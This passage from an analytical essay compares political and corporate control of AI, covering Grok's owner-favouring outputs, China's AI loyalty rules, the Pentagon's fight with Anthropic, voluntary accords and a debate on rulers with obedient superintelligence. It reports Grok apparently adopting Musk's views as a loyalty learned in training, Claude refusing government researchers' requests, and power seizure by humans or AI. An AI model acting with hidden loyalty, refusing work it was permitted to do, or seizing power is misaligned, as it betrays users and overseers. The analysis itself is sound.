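Willison thought this was probably unintended, although it looked like AI that was loyal to its owner. xAI's instructions to Grok did not mention Musk's opinions. Willison suspected that the model had learned in training that Musk owned xAI and treated his views as its own. The company gave a similar explanation a few days later and told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

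Two earlier incidents make it harder to accept an innocent explanation for Grok's behaviour in general. In February 2025, Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added them without asking for approval. In May, Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and then began publishing Grok's instructions.

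No public evidence shows that Musk ordered any of this. Even if he didn't, the episodes suggest that a model could come to favour its owner without anyone planning it. Outsiders noticed because Grok displayed its searches to users. Publishing Grok's instructions helps outsiders catch crude changes to them, but it would not reveal a loyalty that came from training.

Chinese law requires political loyalty in AI output. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that calls for the overthrow of the socialist system. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

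A technical standard from 2024 explains how companies should test for this. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A third has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The third bank stops companies from refusing to discuss politics at all.

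The Chinese government says these rules protect national security and social stability, and they also cover ordinary harms such as discrimination and privacy violations. Even so, the political rules are the clearest case of a state shaping AI to protect its own power. They were still in force in December 2026, and companies have no realistic way to challenge them through Chinese courts or elections.

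xAI changed Grok within days of public criticism, while criticism has had no visible effect on China's rules. That says more about democracy and autocracy than about business and politics, since Musk's company operates where people can publicly mock it and an American official could not legally ban criticism of the president.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By January 2026, the US armed forces were using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks for intelligence analysis and planning. That month, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The demand started a conflict between the government and the company.

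Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its AI, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that the government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that proper oversight did not yet exist, but he did not rule them out permanently.

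The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted either use and pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If the department wanted neither, the two limits should have restricted it very little, unless the two sides meant different things by "surveillance" and "autonomous", which Fortune noted was possible. The department also objected in principle to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

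According to Amodei, officials threatened to remove Claude from their systems and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on the government. They also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove its limits. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the label implied that Claude was dangerous and using the Act implied that it was essential.

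Anthropic's competitors were more willing to accept the demand. Common Dreams reported that the department had already signed an agreement with xAI and was close to one with Google. Amodei refused the demand on 26 February 2026.

The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. By 3 March, the government had also declared the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin described the government's evidence as "slim".

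The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the appeals judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI during a war.

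The final rulings conflicted too. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the laws differ, and the table compares the two cases.

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk under the law | An "adversary" who might compromise a military system | "Any person" who might do so |
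| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider ban blocked permanently | Designation upheld by two votes to one |
| Late in 2026 | Injunction still in force | Designation in force, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

The appeals court's majority asked only whether the Department of War's fear was reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court did not find that Anthropic had bad intentions. The department feared that a refusal by Claude in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.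 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery.

The majority also accepted that the department had skipped legally required steps before acting, but treated this as a harmless error. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic exaggerates, since a court did review the decision, but review is a weak check when the court defers to the government on both the facts and unclear parts of the law.

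The government has a serious argument for controlling how the military uses AI. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI can't reserve control over lawful military uses. Unlike Amodei, the president was elected and can be voted out. If every supplier could veto operations, company leaders would hold military power without constitutional authority.

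That argument justifies cancelling the contract, which Amodei conceded the department was entitled to do, but it doesn't justify making defence contractors stop using Claude for unrelated work. The military also kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had failed, according to CNBC reporting reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This doesn't disprove the concern about reliability, because an army can't replace important software immediately. But the wider ban looks much more like punishment than caution, and that was the part Lin blocked.

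Amodei described only two exceptions in February. In November, Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who oversees research, said the company's terms also rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Either the disagreement had grown or one of them described the terms misleadingly, and an outsider would need to see the contracts to know which.

Anthropic estimates that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. It was able to resist partly because it had many other customers. A small company that depended on military contracts would probably have given in or closed before the court cases ended.

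On 18 November, the administration asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

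### The president as guardrail

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September 2026, and Musk and Altman quickly said they shared his concerns. Two days later, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. It was the third day in a row he had rejected calls for AI safety rules, according to Scribner (2026) in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*.

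In his post, Trump argued against new restrictions on companies and did not propose removing any of the courts' or Congress's powers over him. He also wrote that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He opposed restrictions mainly on the grounds that China might overtake the United States. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, made the same argument.

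Even on that reading, the remark means relying on one person's character, which offers no protection if a later president is weak or foolish, or if a strong and smart president wants to use AI to stay in office. Trump's record fits his opposition to regulation. He revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025 and did not issue a fuller one of his own until June 2026. That order set up a voluntary scheme for government experts to examine powerful models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

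On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the line that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

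Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Companies can therefore choose who checks their work. A board committee is also a weak check at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can choose the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

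Company leaders had asked for help slowing down, while President Trump wanted no restraints on AI. Trump avoided regulation, and the companies got four shared commitments that make it slightly harder for a competitor to skip basic precautions. None of these commitments limits what the government or a company's own leader may do with AI that works as intended.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The group must report to Trump within 120 days, by about February 2027. Its charter covers whether the law should require companies to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton has said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks someone. Two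 Democratic members of Congress questioned whether the group could offer lasting protection without legislation.

Michael, who has publicly defended the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the group, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, is a member. They may have useful expertise, but Anthropic has to discuss its safety failures with officials who are fighting it in court, which gives the company another reason to be careful about what it tells them.

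The group met representatives of the six companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by the January deadline. The deadlines make it easier to check whether each company has done what it agreed to do, but a company that misses one will face no legal penalty.

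### Laws that bind companies

Some governments have passed laws, which companies can't simply withdraw from. The table lists three that apply to developers of the most powerful models.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
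| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

A company with $40 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU up to $1.2 billion in fines, while a $1 million fine under California's law would equal about 13 minutes of its revenue. California's law therefore depends more on embarrassment and whistleblowers than on fines. Its definition of a critical incident also focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may not cover an AI agent that opens somebody's files without hurting anyone.

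Companies have influenced these laws. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. Anthropic supported the milder replacement, SB 53. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Companies had complained about the burden, though several European governments also wanted a delay.

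The US federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill would have banned state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House proposal to override them had not become law by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The administration argues that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down. Inconsistent laws are a fair complaint, but the argument would be more convincing if the federal government had binding rules of its own to replace them.

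These laws restrain companies much more than they restrain governments. The EU AI Act limits how police can use live facial recognition in public places, but it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The California and New York laws apply to developers and don't cover government use. None of the three laws would do much to stop a head of state with an obedient AI army.

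### Character, incentives or constraint

People who fear political leaders more can point to a government that tried to cut a company off from much of its business for refusing a demand. Those who fear company leaders more can cite a chief executive whom the board could not remove, a safety pledge that was dropped when it became inconvenient, and late reports of accidents. These examples are accurate, but they are all conspicuous failures, and nobody has counted how often each kind of leader quietly behaved well.

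One way to look for differences of character is to compare people who faced the same choice. The department made a similar demand of several AI companies, and Amodei refused while xAI agreed. Biden and Trump held the same office but had very different policies on AI oversight. So the views of particular leaders matter. But each comparison is within one group, either executives or politicians, so neither shows whether politicians as a group are more callous than executives. Conscience is also only one possible explanation for Amodei's refusal. Others include his doubts about the technology and a wish to keep employees who would have hated the alternative.

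We can learn more about incentives by following one leader through different choices. In one week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise limiting its own conduct that might have made it lose its position in the AI race, but kept its limits on the government even though they put its government contracts at risk. Trump similarly praised the government's power over companies while offering his own intelligence as the safeguard on the government's side. Political and company leaders both seem to accept limits on others more easily than limits on themselves, a tendency that can be explained without any special ruthlessness.

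Governments and AI companies differed most clearly in how much they could do to an opponent. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including one whose lawyer was working on SB 53. The lawyer called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it was looking for links to Musk, who was suing the company. Defending against a subpoena can be expensive and frightening for a small group. But OpenAI needed a court case to send one, and it could not forbid thousands of other businesses to deal with its critics, the way the president and his secretary of war did with Anthropic within a week.

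Government actions also took longer to correct than company ones. xAI changed Grok's instructions within days, and OpenAI dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares about as quickly. Anthropic won a temporary order after about a month and a final ruling after six months, and one of the two designations was still in force after almost nine. American courts still blocked part of what the government wanted, whereas a Chinese company would have had almost no way to challenge political rules it objected to.

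The record since 2023 therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that the state is the more dangerous opponent than to the claim that politicians are worse people. It doesn't show what an AI executive would do with a president's powers, because none has had them. It also gives some reason to worry about cooperation between governments and AI companies. Anthropic's limits restrained the government only because the company was willing to fight, and state officials restrained OpenAI's restructuring only because they were independent of the company. Neither check would have worked if the same people had controlled both sides.

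## The dispute over how a ruler with obedient AI would behave

Nobody has seen how a political or company leader would behave with unchecked control of AI. In 2026 Seth Herd debated this question with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, and each revised their statement around ten times to answer the other's arguments.

They considered a case in which one person, or a few, had unchecked control of obedient AI far more capable than any human. Herd made his case at greater length in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The outcome of the debate determines how much it matters whether presidents or chief executives would rule better, though the debate was not about that question.

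### Herd's case for secure power

Herd's argument has four steps.

1. Most people wish others more good than ill.
2. Past rulers were cruel mainly because of competition, scarcity and bad information.
3. Unchecked control of obedient AI would remove all three causes.
4. Most people would therefore rule well, and would become better people over time.

In the first step, Herd calls someone "basically good" if they want to help others more than they want to harm them. Someone who cares about strangers only slightly would qualify, and Herd thinks even most psychopaths do. He accepts that powerful people are somewhat worse than average, but points out that most look after their children and pets and give something to charity.

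Herd uses history to support the second step. He argues that Russian nobles exploited their serfs for money, and that some of the worst abuse came from nobles facing financial ruin. He says he learned about serfdom entirely by asking two AI models, so this example deserves little weight. Other disasters came from bad information. A Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. Herd thinks famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though the ratio depends on how we count deaths that a ruler foresaw and accepted.

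In 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him and continued the policy while millions starved. Mao lacked good information partly because he punished people who gave it to him. An AI adviser would have no career to lose, but a ruler could still ignore it.

Herd's third step is easier to accept. Most rulers have had to fear that a rival would kill them and their families, but a ruler with unchecked control would not. Such a ruler could also make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, by telling the AI to do it.

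In the fourth and most original step, Herd thinks that secure power "purifies", because the ruler would have decades or centuries to reflect with an honest and very able AI adviser. Critics who called the ruler a tyrant would pose no threat, and Herd expects the ruler to ask the AI whether they had a point. He also thinks most people would rather be remembered as heroes than as villains if both were equally easy.

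Experiments offer little help in judging this. Power made people aggressive mainly when they felt incompetent, which fits Herd's view, but leaders in another experiment became more corrupt the longer they held power. That second finding may not apply to Herd's ruler, who would already have everything, because the leaders in the experiment had money to gain.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance that the person in control would be truly horrible at 1% to 10%. That leaves at most 9% for every other kind of failure, though he lists several, including a decent ruler who never recognises that some AI systems can suffer and one who permanently blocks moral progress. Someone who worries about Hadshar's missed futures would probably assign them a higher probability. Herd describes his uncertainty as large, and the figures are guesses.

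### cousin_it's case against any ruler

cousin_it thinks that abuse depends mostly on how much more power the ruler has than the subjects. The main example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese terribly at the same time. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligent AI would need nobody's labour.

According to cousin_it, people are not safe just because a ruler has no need of them. The early United States, for example, had little need for Native Americans but still took their land. A ruler with land and resources to spare might be generous to the creatures they liked best, but could design new ones and prefer them to humans. Even a ruler who wanted to help everyone could impose a religion or ideology that nobody could refuse.

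cousin_it's second argument is that rulers want AI that agrees with them. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits is the recent example, though refusing an order is different from giving unwelcome advice, and a ruler might want an AI that obeys every order and is still honest. Surrounded by agreement, the ruler could come to think of other people as less important or less real.

Herd thinks that very capable AI would flatter a ruler only on request, since it must distinguish truth from fantasy to be useful for strategy or invention. But he concedes that leaders surround themselves with flatterers, tend to stick to bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that their avoidance of painful questions will lead them to ask their AI for flattery. This is a large concession, because his fourth step depends on the ruler continuing to listen.

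Jones and Olken's study of leaders' deaths supports part of cousin_it's case, because it found that leaders affected growth mainly where they faced few constraints. But this also means that unconstrained rulers differ a lot in how well they run an economy. If they differ as much in cruelty, character matters most when constraints are weakest. cousin_it can reply that even the best of these autocrats needed workers and soldiers.

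### Whether a little kindness is enough

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* makes an argument similar to Herd's, that AI could make good lives so cheap that a few mildly altruistic politicians or executives could pay for everyone's. A reply to the essay objects that people's urge to lord it over others is often much stronger than their altruism.

A simple model shows what depends on this. Suppose a ruler gives a share *s* of all resources to everyone else and keeps the rest. The ruler puts a weight *a* on other people's welfare and a weight *d* on being far above them, and chooses *s* to maximise

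log(1 − *s*) + (*a* − *d*) × log(*s*)

The logarithms mean that each doubling of someone's resources matters equally. If *a* is larger than *d*, the ruler gives away a share of (*a* − *d*) ÷ (1 + *a* − *d*). Otherwise, the ruler gives away as close to nothing as possible.

If *a* is 0.03 and *d* is 0.02, the ruler gives away about 1%. If AI had made the economy 1,000 times larger, that would be ten times what the world produces today. Herd is therefore right that a ruler who cares very little about others could still make them rich. But if *d* is 0.04 instead, the others get nothing. So two rulers who seem almost identical today, when neither can act freely on these wishes, could differ in whether they leave everyone else rich or with nothing.

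The model also treats domination as a matter of money. A ruler who enjoys obedience might make everyone rich and still decide where they live and what they may say.

One critic accused Herd of wishful thinking. The critic argued that good people refuse to hurt others even when it would benefit them, so rulers who tortured people for profit were evil, not victims of their incentives. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose AI could outproduce everyone else, and that having weak principles doesn't make someone a sadist.

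The critic is right about blame, but Herd's prediction doesn't depend on it. A thief who has everything may stop stealing without becoming more honest. The objection is stronger against the claim that secure power improves people, because a ruler who has run out of reasons to hurt anyone could start again when a new reason appears, and some reasons, such as revenge, don't come from scarcity.

### Whether competition would end

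cousin_it's third argument is that several rulers with powerful AI would compete, and that those who spent least on ordinary people would win. Herd expects such competition to be brief. He also thinks that even 1% of a rapidly growing economy would give people more than they have ever had.

How quickly generosity puts a ruler at a disadvantage depends on how much it slows growth. Suppose two rulers' economies would each grow by 50% a year if they reinvested everything, and one ruler's generosity reduces this to 49.5%. The selfish ruler would need about 200 years to become twice as rich as the generous one. If generosity reduced growth to 45%, it would take about 20 years. If rulers competed only through growth, a slightly generous one would therefore fall behind very slowly, though a small difference could decide a close war.

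*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that generous rulers could protect themselves by threatening devastating retaliation, as North Korea deters the much stronger United States. The reply is that North Korea's example counts against this arrangement, because its weapons protect the regime from foreigners while its citizens have nothing with which to threaten the regime.

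The disagreement is partly about timing. Herd mostly describes a world in which one side has already won and everything is abundant. cousin_it doubts that such a world would arrive, because rivals can spend any amount of wealth on fighting each other. In a later comment, Herd said this explained much of their disagreement, and that without abundance he too would expect rulers to take most of everything and leave scraps.

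### Comfort and status

Several readers doubted that safety would make a ruler wiser. One argued that comfort makes people complacent, since they often improve themselves because something has gone wrong, and that AI could instead offer a ruler endless distractions. The reader compared such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for and never has to grow up.

The same reader challenged the idea that enough time would eventually lead to reflection. Suppose that each year a ruler has a 1% chance of starting to reflect seriously and a 3% chance of making a change to their own mind that prevents it. Given enough time, one of these will almost certainly happen, but reflection will come first in only a quarter of cases (1 ÷ (1 + 3)). Waiting longer doesn't improve those odds, so Herd's centuries of reflection help only if a ruler is unlikely to make such a change early.

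The AI's own outlook could also affect what a ruler concludes after reflection. Herd expects most people to end up favouring roughly everyone's freedom and welfare, while keeping a lot for their own projects. His critic replied that a different AI could steer the same ruler toward Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. If so, whoever trained the AI might influence the future more than the person giving it orders, even without building in a secret loyalty.

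Herd answered that he didn't expect anyone to change their values. He now argued that the values most people already have would be good enough once they could act on them. This argument is simpler than the one about purification, and the objection about complacency doesn't defeat it. But it makes the ruler's initial character much more important, whereas Herd had originally said that a ruler's starting values probably wouldn't affect long-term outcomes.

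Another reader pointed out that many people are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a secure ruler might control culture to protect their reputation. Herd called this a good point, but thought that wanting approval was much less dangerous than fearing torture, and that the easiest way to earn approval would be to make people's lives better.

That is probably true of a ruler who wants to deserve admiration. One who only wants to receive it could have the AI change people's minds directly. Herd mentions this possibility, but thinks it would defeat the purpose of wanting approval. He also thinks it needn't be very harmful, though many people would consider it one of the worst things a ruler could do to them.

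### How many people could be trusted

In an online exchange in January 2025, Herd guessed that 99% of people have more empathy than sadism, and that 90% to 99% of those could be trusted to control the world, or 89% to 98% of humanity. He guessed that about 95% of people in charge of AGI projects have more empathy than sadism, with a similar share among senior American officials. He expected dictatorships to be worse, because he thought sadists and sociopaths tend to win there.

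The other participant was bewildered by these figures and estimated that about 6% of people are narcissists, 4% are sadists and 1% to 10% are psychopaths. Allowing for overlap, this participant estimated that about 8% to 10% of people have at least one of these traits.

The figure for narcissism is among the higher estimates. In a survey of almost 35,000 American adults, Stinson and colleagues (2008) found that 6.2% had met the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder at some point in their lives. Trull and colleagues (2010) reanalysed the same survey, counting a symptom only if it caused distress or impairment, and got 1%.

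The range for psychopathy is reasonable. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled earlier studies of the general public and found a prevalence of 4.5% overall and 1.2% in the studies that used the standard clinical checklist. The figure for sadism is the hardest to check because the American diagnostic manual dropped sadistic personality disorder in 1994 and questionnaires have no agreed cutoff.

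These figures don't refute Herd's 99%, because most narcissists and many psychopaths don't want other people to suffer. Sadism is the trait that matters. If 4% of people are sadists, Herd's figure is right only if at most a quarter of them wish others more harm than good. That is possible, since someone can enjoy cruelty in some situations and still love their family, but nobody seems to have measured what share of sadists wish others more harm than good.

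Dark traits also explain only a small part of the disagreement. The other participant guessed that more than half of all people either have such traits or would become corrupt with so much power, and that more than half of the rest would make disastrous mistakes despite good intentions. That leaves fewer than 25% who would rule well. Even if nobody had dark traits, most of the gap between 25% and Herd's 89% would remain.

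The two disagreed less about selection. Herd's guesses imply that people who wish others more harm than good are five times as common among leaders of AGI projects as among the public (5% against 1%). The other participant guessed that the odds of narcissism and psychopathy are also about five times as high among these leaders, so if 6% of the public were narcissists, about 24% of the leaders would be.

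Herd also said he didn't think power was correlated with sadism, which seems to conflict with his own numbers. In the earlier example, where 1 person in 10,000 becomes a leader, a rise from 1% to 5% requires a correlation of about 0.18 between malevolence and success. He might mean that leaders have less empathy but no more sadism, which would also worsen the balance.

Herd considered hereditary monarchs the closest historical comparison to someone with this much power. Many ruled well and many badly, and he thought the bad ones often lived among courtiers who didn't care about commoners. He abandoned a draft on the subject because he grew less certain as he wrote it.

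### Who would take control, and who would decline

In his comparison of human and AI rulers, Davidson argued that estimates for the average leader are a poor guide to how someone who has seized power would behave. He thinks people differ enormously in how moral they are, so a strong selection process could favor someone far worse than average. He also thinks people in general aren't very moral, because evolution often rewarded selfishness when people could get away with it, and people still learn from experience that it sometimes benefits them.

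He suggests that willingness to take over depends more on respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on long-term goals. Someone without that respect might seize power even if they would use it to cure diseases, while a selfish person with a strong sense of what is forbidden might refuse to. The filter would then remove scrupulous people more reliably than it removed unkind ones.

This gives some support to both sides of the debate. Herd has in mind roughly a ruler with kind goals and few scruples. But the person most likely to take control would have few scruples, and scruples protect other people when a ruler stops being kind or becomes convinced that a terrible act is for the best.

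Davidson accepts that secure power would remove many practical reasons for bad behaviour, even for people with dark traits. Revenge and sadism would remain as motives, which is partly why he leans toward thinking that a human who seized power could be a worse ruler than an AI that did. He also worries about foolish mistakes, though a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid many of them.

Herd thinks good people would take over too. They might hesitate at first, but he expects them to act if a reliable AI told them that things would probably go much worse otherwise, perhaps ending in human extinction or a permanent dystopia. If so, the eventual ruler would be kinder on average than Davidson fears, but takeovers would be more common. An ambitious person would also be eager to believe the same warning.

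He also disputes that ruthlessness is the usual route to the top, since people often gain power because others trust them. He adds that people inside a company know its leaders far better than voters know politicians. This is a reason to expect companies to choose leaders slightly better than voters do, though OpenAI's staff and directors knew their chief executive personally and still reached opposite conclusions about him.

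### What Herd and cousin_it agree on

After the debate, Herd concluded that he and cousin_it had mostly been making separate points. Herd was arguing against giving everyone AI that could take over the world, while cousin_it was arguing against putting an elite in charge of transformative AI. Both positions can be right. Herd thought they agreed that it would be better not to build superintelligent AI, or to build AI that follows good values instead of a person's orders.

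Herd and cousin_it still disagree about how dangerous a single ruler would be, and about the main alternative, which is for many people to have powerful AI. Herd fears that if many people had AI capable of inventing weapons, someone vicious would eventually use it, and thinks preventing this would take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would have unchecked control anyway. cousin_it expects defences to improve along with weapons, and thinks ordinary people need some AI of their own to resist the powerful. Herd accepts that sharing today's weaker AI widely probably makes the world safer, so their disagreement about sharing AI is mainly over when to stop.

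### What each view implies for presidents and chief executives

If cousin_it is right, the character of the person in control matters little. A president and a chief executive with unchecked control would do roughly equal harm, so moving power from one to the other would matter only if it changed the total chance of a takeover. Evidence about whether politicians have more or less empathy than founders would hardly affect the choice between them.

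The ruler's behavior would depend on constraints instead. A company leader who still answers to independent courts and police would be safer than a head of state who commands them. This is an argument against both nationalizing AI companies and deregulating them, since a company leader who escaped the state's control would be just as dangerous. cousin_it would also object to a contest between a government and a few companies, because ordinary people would have no power over the winner.

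If Herd is right, most leaders of either kind would rule well, and nearly all the danger comes from the few who want others to suffer. The comparison then depends on how common such people are in each group. If they make up 1% of the public, and malevolence correlates at 0.2 with success in politics and 0.1 with success in business, they would be about 5.9% of top politicians and 2.6% of top founders. Moving power from politicians to founders would then more than halve the chance of a horrible ruler.

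Nobody knows the real correlations, and they could be the opposite. The studies of politicians mostly measured narcissism, Machiavellianism and honesty, which reveal little about sadism. Herd guesses that senior American officials and leaders of AGI projects are at about the same level, with dictatorships well below both. He thinks whether a leader rose in a democracy or a dictatorship matters more than whether they rose in politics or business.

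Herd's view also makes it more urgent to choose the right individuals. He expects that the sitting American president will probably decide when to restrict access to dangerous AI, and he suggests putting a lot of effort into the 2028 presidential election. On his view, screening for malevolence would also be valuable, because removing a small number of people would remove most of the risk. If cousin_it is right, screening would achieve much less, since the people who passed would also become abusive.

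On either view, sharing control looks better than relying on one ruler. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, because if the members' wishes were averaged, the others would usually outweigh one horrible member. cousin_it's reasoning supports sharing control among many more people, since a small group could still treat everyone else badly.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* supports a larger number for a different reason. It estimates that between 10,000 and a million powerholders would give the best chance of a nearly ideal future, assuming they differ as much as randomly chosen people. The estimate leaves out fairness and the bad selection of powerholders that often comes with concentrated power, and the paper says that including them would probably favour sharing power even more widely. A cabinet or a company board has far fewer members, and they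 would probably be much more alike than randomly chosen people.
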